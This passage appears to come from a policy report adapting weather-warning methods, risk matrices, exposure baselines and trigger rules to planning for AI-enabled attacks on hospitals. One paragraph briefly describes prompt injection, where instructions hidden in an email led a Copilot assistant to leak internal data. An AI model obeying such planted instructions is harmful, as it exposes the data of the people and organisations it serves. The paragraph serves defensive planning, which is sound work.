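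It is also hard to check whether the colours are right. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report that the Met Office reviews its impact-based warnings subjectively but does not verify them objectively, and that a recent attempt at more objective verification ran into difficulties. Wind speed can be measured, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a storm caused "some disruption". A successful warning also reduces the damage, so it may look exaggerated afterwards.

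The road-salting experiments described earlier give the ministry more useful evidence about wording. They suggest that a hospital warning should include the probability and the advice as well as the likely impact.

### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Risk analysts have long criticised matrices. In 2008 Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. If severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. In 2014 Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined matrices in the oil and gas industry and showed that the rankings can depend on arbitrary choices in designing the scales.

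Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, give a simple example. Suppose a warning system has three levels of harmful weather, and a forecaster issues a warning only if at least one of them has a probability of 10 per cent or more. Now compare two forecasts:

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | None |
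| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | Yellow |

Forecast A is more threatening, with a higher chance of harmful weather and a real chance of an extreme event. But it produces no warning because the forecaster has split the 27 per cent into three parts, each below 10 per cent.

Taggart and Wilke solve this by making the levels overlap. The forecaster gives the chance of at least moderate weather, at least severe weather, and extreme weather. For Forecast A these are 27, 18 and 9 per cent, so it gets at least a yellow warning. In their example of a rain warning for Sydney, the levels start at 100, 150 and 200 mm in 24 hours, and the probability categories change at 10, 40 and 70 per cent. The forecaster ticks a box for each level, and the warning takes the highest colour among them.

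Definite numbers also let others score the forecasts later. Under Taggart and Wilke's scoring method, forecasters get the best expected score by choosing the boxes that match their real beliefs. Without definite categories, two forecasters who agree on every probability could issue warnings of different colours.

They identify another fault in the Met Office's matrix that also applies to the flood version above. The bottom row, which covers the lowest likelihood category, has no minimum, yet some of its boxes are yellow. A severe flood is always slightly possible, so a literal reading would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning. In practice, forecasters require some small likelihood before they issue one. A matrix for AI risks would need a written minimum, because experts can nearly always imagine a catastrophe they cannot rule out.

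Supporters of matrices can reply that forecasters do not use them to calculate risk, but to express a judgement already reached from the evidence. WMO's *Glossary* (2022) accordingly defines a risk matrix as a "warning communication format". This is a good defence of a public warning that shows the ticked box and explains it in words, but a poor one when the colour alone releases money, because a ranking error would then send the money to the wrong place.

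Koessler and Schuett (2023) go further than this defence allows. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, they "strongly recommend" risk matrices because matrices help companies compare risks and set priorities, the use that Cox criticised. But they warn that none of the techniques they review, even in combination, is enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. A company could use a matrix to explain its priorities to its board, but it would do better to set those priorities by estimating how much harm each safeguard would prevent.

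### AI in Britain's national risk assessment

The British government also ranks national emergencies by likelihood and impact, in its National Security Risk Assessment. Organisations take responsibility for particular risks. Clements notes that the Met Office is one of these organisations and has a critical stake in more than 30 other risks.

AI fits poorly into this system. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those assessed as less likely than one in 100,000 years. The assessment also treats AI as a chronic driver of risk rather than an acute risk that could cause a sudden emergency.

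A two-year horizon is long enough for the invented ministry, which needs nine months, but not for slower work such as legislation. The EU's AI Act took 40 months. If a government starts a law that takes as long when the risk is two years away, it will finish 16 months late.

The likelihood minimum of one in 100,000 years, or 0.001 per cent a year, is less of an obstacle. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, the median forecast of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, 300 times as high. Even the 25th-percentile forecast, 0.005 per cent, was five times the minimum. A bigger difficulty is that officials must settle on one likelihood when credible forecasters differ by a factor of 60 or more.

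Ranking a danger correctly doesn't guarantee good preparation. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's plans did not cover a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose testing what a government could do in many different AI emergencies, without first ranking them by likelihood. Their pilot rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, and they present the results as an illustration.

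### Risk tiers for AI models

AI risk tiers classify the system that could cause a danger and specify in advance what its developer must do, whereas a weather warning tells people about a danger they face. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose basing the tiers on expected harm, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, where both can be estimated. Developers would classify a model before training and keep reclassifying it through release and afterward. If no safeguard could reduce the risk to an acceptable tier, they should not deploy the model.

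A likely small harm and an unlikely large one can share a tier, as they do in a yellow warning. In one illustration, an 85 per cent chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 and 5 per cent might make both unacceptable.

These percentages also imply a judgement about how bad serious harm is. Let h be the insignificant harm and H the serious one. If a single limit on expected harm separates the tiers, 0.05H must exceed 0.85h, so H must be more than 17 times h. Also, 0.01H must be below 0.95h, so H must be less than 95 times h. A developer who thinks serious harm is a thousand times worse than insignificant harm would have to reject the 1 per cent risk too. Caputo and colleagues point out that, without regulation, AI companies make these choices about acceptable risk.

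Some harms don't suit this method. The consequences of losing control of an AI system vary so widely that estimates of their severity have large margins of error, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. For these harms, Caputo and colleagues suggest describing a set of harmful scenarios. The top tier would mean that a scenario had fully occurred, and lower tiers that it had partly occurred. If even that is impossible, developers would fall back on capability thresholds.

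They expect numerical tiers to work best for cyberattacks, because security specialists already have methods for managing the risk and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect minor attacks on weak systems to come before major attacks on strong ones, which would give planners time to learn. The sudden jump in AISI's Zero Energy results casts some doubt on this second expectation. If real attacks improve as suddenly, hospitals may see few minor incidents before a serious one.

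A developer's tier cannot replace a hospital warning, because the same model may pose far more danger to a poorly defended clinic than to a well-defended hospital. Caputo and colleagues recognise that developers lack some of this information and suggest that public bodies such as AISI supply it.

### A matrix for the hospitals

The ministry can adapt a method from weather services. *Implementing Multi-Hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services*, from GFDRR, a World Bank programme on disaster risk, lists five steps: develop the matrix, identify the hazards, assess vulnerabilities, write the impact tables, and write advisory tables. All definitions and percentages below are invented.

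The ministry defines three levels of harm from an attack by an open-weight AI model:

- minor: a hospital loses an office system for less than a day;
- significant: a hospital cancels operations or turns ambulances away for more than a day;
- severe: ten or more hospitals lose clinical systems in the same week.

The warning scale follows Taggart and Wilke in having overlapping levels and definite limits for each likelihood category. Its colours come from the flood matrix, and it has no warning level below 0.5 per cent.

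| Chance within 18 months | Minor or worse | Significant or worse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: 50% or more | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium: 20% to under 50% | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low: 5% to under 20% | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low: 0.5% to under 5% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

To choose the boxes, the ministry needs four probabilities, and it should record where each one comes from:

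| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models cross the ministry's threshold within 18 months | 35% | Partly data: test results and past delays, weighted by judgement |
| Criminals then use them successfully against the ministry's hospitals | 50% | Guess |
| Such attacks do significant harm or worse | 40% | Guess |
| Such attacks do severe harm | 5% | Guess: WannaCry shows that it can happen, but not how often |

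The chance of at least minor harm is 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5 per cent. Multiplying this by 40 per cent gives a 7 per cent chance of significant harm or worse, and multiplying it by 5 per cent gives a 0.9 per cent chance of severe harm. The boxes for these three levels of harm are green, yellow and yellow, so the ministry issues a yellow warning.

Revising a guess about harm can change the warning's colour when a large change in the forecast does not. Suppose new test results raise the forecast in the first row from 35 to 80 per cent. The three chances become 40, 16 and 2 per cent. All three boxes are yellow, so the warning stays yellow even though the risk has more than doubled. But if the ministry also raises its guess about significant harm from 40 to 60 per cent, that chance becomes 24 per cent and the warning turns amber.

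The ministry should start patching without waiting for an amber warning, because both 35 and 80 per cent are above its trigger for that programme. The colour is for hospital managers, and the advisory table should list what they should do for each box. If a yellow warning is for an unlikely but severe attack, they might test their backups and agree on which hospitals would take emergency patients. If it is for probable but minor disruption, they might print the next day's appointments each evening.

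The warning should also include how much time remains. Taggart and Wilke describe matrices in which the same box can be given a higher colour as the event approaches. This suits storms, because people can do most of their preparation in a day or two. But a hospital that needs nine months to patch its systems cannot finish in time if it first sees an amber warning a month before an attack.

The ministry can improve its weakest entries by recording how past attacks on its hospitals turned out. If 30 of the last 100 successful attacks forced hospitals to cancel operations or turn ambulances away for more than a day, it would have a reason to lower its 40 per cent estimate to 30. But that figure would come from attacks by human criminals, and the ministry would have to revise it as AI changes how attackers work and hospitals change the systems they depend on.

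## Estimate who and what is exposed, and why AI offers no stable baseline

The hypothetical health ministry guessed that criminals would have a 50 per cent chance of attacking its hospitals successfully once open-weight models crossed its threshold. That chance depends partly on how many hospital systems have flaws an attacker could use. A count of such systems is an example of an exposure baseline. Planners combine the baseline with a forecast of the hazard to estimate the harm, so it has to stay fairly steady between the count and the event.

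### How flood forecasters estimate damage

Flood forecasters start with a map of how deep the water will probably be. They lay it over census data to count the people in each area, and over building records to find the houses, schools and clinics. They also need a damage curve, which engineers draw from past floods. It gives the share of a building's value that owners typically lose at each depth. The expected damage is

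D = Σ vᵢ × d(hᵢ)

where vᵢ is the value of building i, hᵢ is the depth of water there, and d(h) is the share lost at depth h.

An invented town has 1,000 houses worth 100,000 each. Forecasters expect a flood to put 300 of them under half a metre of water and another 100 under a metre and a half. If owners lose 20 per cent of the value at the first depth and 45 per cent at the second, the damage is 300 × 20,000 + 100 × 45,000, or 10.5 million. Forecasters repeat the calculation for many possible floods to find how likely each level of damage is.

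The maps matter because similar weather can do very different damage. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Germany in 2021. A few weeks before that summer's devastating floods, similar weather had almost no impact in the north-east, because the land there is less hilly and its sandy soil absorbs rain faster. The weather warnings before the floods were timely and correct, but the authorities did not anticipate the impact.

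A baseline also goes out of date. If builders add 200 houses where the water will be half a metre deep, the same flood causes 14.5 million in damage, 38 per cent more than before. In most towns, building on that scale takes years, and officials can track it through building permits.

### Plans that assume exposure will stay the same

Even for floods and storms, few plans account for changing risk. In the Climate Centre's 2026 review of 40 anticipatory action plans, Stephens and colleagues found that 93 per cent assessed current exposure and vulnerability, but only one plan (3 per cent) assessed how these would change. Thirty-four plans cited climate change as a reason for acting early, but only 18 per cent accounted for future changes in the hazard or allowed for larger actions in an unprecedented event.

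Flooding in South Sudan has affected more than a million people since 2020. Refugees from the war in Sudan then moved into the country, and estimates of how many people a flood could reach soon became useless.

Stephens and colleagues advise planners to abandon static exposure data and review their figures at least once a year. Some organisations already check their lists just before they act. The Nepal Red Cross does this in its heatwave plans because migrant workers are missing from its lists of vulnerable people. In Somalia, where the official map of vulnerable people was about four years old, staff compared it with recent field reports.

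*Interdisciplinary perspectives on multi-risk Anticipatory Action* (De Boer, Matanó and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger set of plans. Most triggers are based on one weather hazard, with people's vulnerability considered only as background. In the Philippines, agencies had planned to hand out cash before cyclones, but earlier events had disrupted markets and raised prices so much that cash was no longer workable.

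### How fast AI use changes, and how hard it is to count

Businesses adopt AI much faster than developers build on a flood plain. A firm that uses AI is exposed to some of its dangers, such as errors in its output, leaks of confidential data, or the sudden loss of a service the firm depends on. Adoption figures are therefore one possible baseline for exposure, although someone using AI can still attack a firm that doesn't use it.

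The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the results. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent. A planner who used the mid-January count and then spent nine months preparing would have finished with about a third more firms using AI than the plan assumed.

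The Bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group reports that adoption by that definition rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounts, and the first result was 17.3 per cent. Most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

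No single conversion factor can join the two series, because the gap between them varies by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the old and new figures for each industry. Reported use rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing and by 47 per cent in professional services.

The second change came in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the survey now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the older term was AI. In the next results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They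 Use AI*). Nobody has established that the new name caused these shifts, but a planner can't rule it out.

The result also depends on whether the survey counts firms or workers. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a fourth figure by weighting the Bureau's own answers by employment:

| What the figure counts | Share |
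|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs (household survey) | 41% |
| Workforce at firms that have adopted AI (survey of executives) | 78% |

Allen suggests that much of the gap between the first and last figures exists because large firms use AI more and employ most people. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter too, including how each survey frames its question, how much the person answering knows, and whether executives feel pressure to say they use AI.

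A yes-or-no count of users also does not measure how much people depend on the technology. Only 12 per cent of workers in the household survey used generative AI every day. A firm where one person occasionally uses AI to draft an advertisement and a firm that cannot take orders without it both count as users, although an outage would hurt the second far more.

### New uses, new attackers and new defences

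As AI models improve, people connect them to systems that no earlier inventory covered. If a hospital installs an assistant that reads staff email, an attacker can hide instructions in a message and hope that the assistant follows them. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant. A single email could have made the assistant leak internal data without anyone clicking on a link. Microsoft knew of no customer harmed by the flaw, but the exposure had not existed before organisations installed the assistant.

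The number of capable attackers also changes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, and demand money from them. Another had used Claude to build ransomware, which they seemed unable to write unaided, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. These accounts come from the company's own investigations, so nobody knows how typical they are. But a ministry that counted only the skilled criminal groups of 2023 would have missed such people.

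Meanwhile, the people at risk improve their defences. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it should help, partly by giving them access to advanced AI models. If the scheme works, an older baseline will overstate the danger to these organisations, but planners cannot assume it will work because companies take part voluntarily.

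A warning can change the number of people at risk. Reichstein and colleagues argue that an air pollution forecast would be most useful if it gave both the number of people the pollution would harm if nobody acted and the number it would harm under an evacuation plan. The invented ministry should likewise publish the expected harm with and without patches, because if its yellow warning persuades hospitals to patch their systems, the estimate behind the warning will no longer be correct.

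Protection can also create new exposure. De Boer and colleagues note that reinforcing shelters against cyclones can make them dangerously hot, depending on the material. Software has similar trade-offs. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike software that organisations had installed for security crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and left many English doctors' surgeries without their appointment systems.

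### Harm without a map or a damage curve

Exposure to a software flaw can't be mapped by location as flood risk near a river can, because the flaw exists wherever the software runs. A hospital may also suffer from an attack on a company it has never inspected. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. Counting unpatched computers in hospitals could not have predicted the effects. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 per cent of hospitals reported financial effects and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care.

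Planners also lack the data needed to draw a damage curve for AI. Data are incomplete even for the WannaCry attack of 2017, which investigators studied closely. The National Audit Office reported that the English health service had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments but estimated the true number at more than 19,000. Officials did not know how many organisations had lost access to records because they shared systems with an infected trust.

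Records of AI incidents are weaker still. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and they usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so the number of entries can grow because journalists pay more attention, even if incidents do not increase. A flood engineer can look up what a metre of water did to a brick house, but a health ministry has no comparable evidence of how a more capable AI model affects a hospital of a given size.

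### Added risk compared with what

To judge how dangerous a model is, testers often measure how much it adds to what people could already do. The laboratory trial described earlier compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. But the internet is improving too, since search engines now write answers with AI and anyone can download an open-weight model. If testers repeat the trial in two years, the comparison group will have better tools, and the same model may appear to add less.

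Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task, and each of the next five models raises that chance by two percentage points. Each model adds little to the one before, so people may see no reason to delay any single release. After the fifth, the novice's chance is 12 per cent, six times the chance with 2021 tools.

One solution is to compare every model with the same baseline year. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined its "high" level for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. With a fixed year, testers can compare results across models and see the total increase in help since then. But the comparison becomes harder to make over time, because people who have worked with AI for years cannot forget what they learned from it. The result also includes help that anyone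 can already get from an older model, so withholding the new one may achieve less than the result suggests.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what it adds to the models already available. A government deciding how much protection to build needs to know the combined effect of all available models, because an attacker can use any of them. The invented ministry is making the second kind of decision, so it should keep a fixed starting year.

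### Exposed jobs and young workers

Employment has the best data of any AI exposure, and researchers still disagree about what the data mean. Most studies begin with O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock sorted those tasks into three main groups:

- E1: a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality;
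- E2: people could save that much time only with further software built on the model;
- E0: neither would save that much time.

Human reviewers and GPT-4 both labelled the tasks. Later researchers have widely used one of the resulting scores, which is the share of tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. An occupation with 20 tasks, four in E1 and eight in E2, would score 4/20 + 0.5 × 8/20, or 40 per cent. If software companies then built the missing tools for all eight E2 tasks, the score would rise to 60 per cent, although the job had not changed.

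That difference is large across the economy. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that workers could do about 15 per cent of tasks much faster with a model alone, and 47 to 56 per cent with software built on it. Companies have built a lot of such software since 2023, so many of the original labels are probably out of date. A high score also does not measure whether workers will lose their jobs, since an accountant who finishes each client's books in half the time may take on more clients.

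Other indices measure what people do with AI. For its Economic Index of February 2025, Anthropic matched a large sample of conversations with Claude to the same O*NET tasks. It found that about 36 per cent of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. It also separated automation, where the model does the task, from augmentation, where it helps a person do it. This method avoids guesses about what models could do, which can rank an occupation highly before anyone in it uses AI. But it covers only one company's customers, programming accounted for an unusually large share of their conversations, and scores based on use can change with the next product release.

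Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined both kinds of index with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

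Remote work is a competing explanation. Many highly exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, can also be done from home. Employers may find beginners harder to train at a distance, or may discover that someone abroad can do the same work for less. Either would reduce the hiring of young people in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect.

In the first version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the pattern did not depend on jobs suited to remote work and remained when they left out computer occupations. This is fairly good evidence against remote work as the whole explanation. It is harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes after late 2022, including higher interest rates, which may have hit some exposed industries more than others.

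Surveys of firms are less alarming. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records for 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

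Both sets of findings could be true. A company that hires two fewer graduates may not regard this as an effect of AI, and an average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. The payroll records are better for noticing such a fall early, because they arrive monthly and cover millions of workers, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. A government that wants to help young workers whatever the cause can use the records now, for example to trigger a policy when they show job losses.

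The evidence for forecasts of future losses is much weaker. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. A planner who needs a baseline for 2029 does not yet know whether AI will reduce or increase employment.

### The same forecast with 400 or 1,200 unpatched systems

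The invented ministry can now test how much its warning depends on the number of exposed systems. Suppose its earlier estimates assumed 1,200 unpatched systems. If open-weight models crossed the threshold, those estimates gave a 50 per cent chance of a successful attack, a 20 per cent chance of significant harm or worse (0.5 × 0.4), and a 2.5 per cent chance of severe harm (0.5 × 0.05).

What if there were only 400? Assume that every system adds the same independent risk. The chance that no attack succeeds was 50 per cent with 1,200 systems. With a third as many, it is the cube root of 0.5, or 79.4 per cent, which leaves a 20.6 per cent chance of at least one success. The same method gives 7.2 per cent for significant harm and 0.8 per cent for severe harm. Multiplying each figure by the unchanged forecast of 35 per cent gives these results on the ministry's warning scale:

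| Chance within 18 months | 400 systems | 1,200 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm or worse | 7.2% (green) | 17.5% (green) |
| Significant harm or worse | 2.5% (green) | 7.0% (yellow) |
| Severe harm | 0.3% (below the scale) | 0.9% (yellow) |
| Warning | Green | Yellow |

If the ministry's register lists 400 unpatched systems and a new scan finds 1,200, the warning should turn yellow even though the capability forecast is still 35 per cent. Finding the other 800 systems raises the chance of significant harm to 7 per cent. If the count had stayed at 400 and the forecast had risen to 80 per cent, the chance would have been 5.7 per cent.

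The assumption of independent risks is doubtful because many hospitals run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to enter all of them. The number of systems would then affect how many hospitals an attack disrupts at once more than whether it succeeds, and severe harm would rise faster than the table implies.

The count also affects the trigger for the patching programme. With 1,200 systems, patching cost 40 million and saved an expected 200 million, so the trigger was 20 per cent. With 400 systems, if a successful attack still costs 400 million, the expected saving is about 83 million. If the programme's cost also falls by two-thirds, the trigger becomes 16 per cent. If the cost stays at 40 million because most of it pays for permanent staff and testing equipment, the trigger becomes 48 per cent, and a forecast of 35 per cent no longer justifies patching. A ministry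 that fixes a trigger for several years should therefore record the exposure count it used.

### Working without a fixed baseline

One remedy is to survey more often, but frequent surveys bring their own errors. In the Census results for health care, reported AI use went from 21.6 per cent in late January 2026 to 18.6 per cent two weeks later and 21.8 per cent two weeks after that. The dip was surely survey error. Averages over several surveys are steadier but slower to show a real change.

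Surveys can also cover firms' plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6 per cent were using it. Expectations were less accurate in the third quarter of 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by 14 per cent, according to TechInformed. Such answers give planners some notice of how exposure will change, provided the survey question stays the same.

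Authorities can use a stress test to find out who is exposed without estimating the number of attackers or the capability of their models. In 2024 the European Central Bank told 109 banks to assume that an attack had got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to show how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them went through a more extensive test. A health ministry could learn which hospitals cope badly by telling each one to work without its patient records for three days. But a hospital that passes this test may still fail when a supplier collapses, so the ministry would have to vary the scenario.

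Disaster managers are also beginning to test their plans this way. De Boer and colleagues describe how the Red Cross in Madagascar, which had no flood plan, checked whether its cyclone procedures would still work if a flood came at the same time. They add that such tests are not yet routine.

A range is useful when every count within it leads to the same decision. If the ministry knows only that it has between 400 and 1,200 unpatched systems, and the programme's cost rises with the number, its trigger for patching lies between 16 and 20 per cent. A forecast of 35 per cent is above both figures, so officials can start patching while they finish the count. They cannot use the range to choose a warning colour, because the lower count gives green and the higher count yellow. The safer choice is to issue the yellow warning and explain that it rests on the higher count.

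A trigger can also depend on change. In South Sudan, the flooding after 2020 was so extensive that a trigger based on past extremes would have started action every year. Stephens and colleagues report that the South Sudan Red Cross instead defined a shock as an extreme increase in the flooded area from its seasonal minimum. In planning for migration, the Honduran Red Cross takes additional action only if it expects more people to arrive than it has the capacity to assist.

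The invented ministry could copy the Honduran rule. It would compare the number of serious flaws that researchers report in hospital software each month with the number its technicians can patch, and hire more technicians when they are likely to fall behind. This would detect a sudden increase in AI-discovered flaws without an estimate of the number of attackers. It would miss a danger that stays high, such as a backlog of old scanners that nobody can patch, so the ministry would still need a limit on the total.

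De Boer and colleagues found that triggers with changing thresholds were still being piloted and that nobody had properly evaluated them. Such triggers may also be hard to explain. One practitioner told Stephens and colleagues that people do not trust a trigger system that is too complex for them to understand, and blame it first when something goes wrong. A ministry would do well to start with one changing measurement and add others only if that one proves inadequate.

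Some of these difficulties disappear when the exposed things can be counted directly, and installed software is the best example. Few flood managers have ever had a count as precise and current as the one made of Microsoft's Exchange email servers in March 2021. Early that month, Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in Exchange that attackers were already using. Microsoft and the security company RiskIQ scanned the internet and found nearly 400,000 Exchange servers. By 9 March slightly more than 100,000 were still vulnerable, and by 12 March the number had fallen to about 82,000.

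Even this count had limits, because a scan from outside finds only systems connected to the internet, and patching a server does not remove an attacker who is already inside. The scan also does not show how badly patients would suffer if a server failed. But a hospital owner can scan its internal networks too, every week and at little cost. The ministry should use those scans for its patching decisions, date every count, and never use an old one to decide whether to release money. It will have to rely on ranges and stress tests for attackers, suppliers and the effects on patients.

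## Decide who acts, with what money and powers, and when to stop

A forecast above the trigger has no effect until someone with authority spends money or gives an order. The scheme's designers have to choose between an automatic trigger, which starts the action as soon as the forecast reaches the agreed level, and a discretionary trigger, which sends the forecast to an official who decides whether to act. They also have to settle where the money comes from, what the law allows, and when the action ends.

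### Automatic triggers and officials who can say no

An automatic trigger is quick, and people can rely on it. A supplier will hold stock for a relief agency more readily if payment doesn't depend on a meeting. Officials are also less likely to be blamed for a false alarm if everyone agreed on the rule beforehand. But if the forecast is bad, nobody is in a position to correct it. In Malawi in 2016, the insurer's model missed the drought, and money came only after people reviewed the case and overrode the result.

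The cost-loss rule can show when an official's veto is worth having. In the earlier example, a flood trigger started action 20 times, with 15 floods and five false alarms. Suppose an official reviews each case and stops three of the five false alarms, but also stops two of the 15 actions that people needed. Each veto saves the cost of acting, C, but the two mistaken vetoes each lead to a loss, A, that acting would have avoided. The five vetoes are therefore worth 5C − 2A, which is positive only if C is more than 40 per cent of A. An official with this record should have a veto over an expensive evacuation but not over cheap text messages. The review also takes time, which lowers the value of the veto but isn't included in this calculation.

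The Philippine Red Cross combines the two methods. One trigger in its typhoon plan is an official forecast, 72 hours before landfall, of 185 km/h winds in certain regions. ReliefWeb reports that forecasts for Typhoon Fung-Wong, known locally as Uwan, reached this level in November 2025, and that the Red Cross also considered whether its local branches could do the work before it activated the plan. This kind of check can catch practical problems without restarting the debate about the forecast.

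Another compromise is to make action the default. It starts at the trigger unless a named official stops it within, say, six hours and publishes the reasons. If the official does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas under an ordinary discretionary trigger it would not.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The floods in Valencia show how much time a discretionary system can lose. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, forecasts the rain, and the Júcar river authority measures the rivers. The regional government decides whether to send an alert to every mobile phone in the area. The agencies' own records give this sequence:

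| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 7.30 a.m. | AEMET raises its rain warning for parts of Valencia province to red, the highest level |
| About noon | The river authority reports a flow of 264 cubic metres a second in the Poyo ravine, which runs through Valencia's suburbs |
| 4.13 p.m. | It reports that the flow has fallen to about 28 |
| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 6.43 p.m. | The river authority reports 1,686 cubic metres a second |
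| 8.11 p.m. | The regional government sends the phone alert |

The alert went out at 8.11 p.m., more than 12 hours after the red warning. By then the water had overrun towns such as Paiporta. More than 220 people died in the province. The message told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, although people were drowning in garages and on ground floors. An investigating judge later called the alert late and its content mistaken.

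Regional officials blamed the river authority, which sent them no message about the ravine between 4.13 and 6.43 p.m. The authority replied that its readings were public in real time and that issuing alerts was not its job. Both statements may be accurate, which suggests the rules were at fault as well as the people. No rule required a given reading in the ravine to trigger an alert to people's phones. The University of Valencia had acted on the forecast alone, cancelling the day's classes the evening before.

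A staged rule would have suited Valencia better than one that sent a phone alert on every red warning. The Madrid region sent such an alert on a red warning in September 2023, and many people in the capital complained when the worst of the rain missed them, although it flooded towns to the south-west. In Valencia, the red warning could have automatically closed schools and convened the committee at breakfast time, and a river level could have triggered the phone alert. Even if the trigger had been the 6.43 p.m. reading, the alert would have gone out almost an hour and a half sooner.

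### The Philippine law on imminent disasters

Valencia's officials had the legal power to act early but did not use it. In the Philippines, the law often hindered early action because much of the emergency money became available only after an authority declared a "state of calamity". President Rodrigo Duterte declared one for six regions five days after Typhoon Rai made landfall in December 2021. According to BusinessWorld, his cabinet secretary said officials first needed a full assessment of the damage.

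Local governments had the same difficulty. Ilocos Norte had to declare a state of calamity before it could use its calamity fund for relief, a provincial official explains in the Philippine News Agency's *Ilocos Norte declares state of calamity due to 'Julian'* (2024). Similarly, the World Bank would release money from a standby credit line only after the president declared a calamity or a public health emergency, according to GMA News' *PH ready to tap World Bank's $500-M standby credit line*.

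The forecasts were good enough to act on. Estrada (2024) notes in *S. No. 2643*, an early Senate bill on the subject, that before Typhoon Rai made landfall officials had identified seven regions as high-risk, six of which were later placed under a state of calamity.

With *Republic Act No. 12287* (2025), the Congress of the Philippines created a second kind of declaration, the state of imminent disaster. When the bill was filed, the Anticipation Hub's *The Philippines files its Declaration of a State of Imminent Disaster* expected it to become the first national law on anticipatory action anywhere. The president may declare a state of imminent disaster on the recommendation of the national disaster council, and mayors and governors may do so on the recommendation of the regional councils. The council must first carry out a risk assessment that meets two conditions:

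- the forecast impacts are severe, or the council judges them equivalent after considering local risks and the capacity to cope;
- there is a lead time of three days, which may be extended to five, in which to act.

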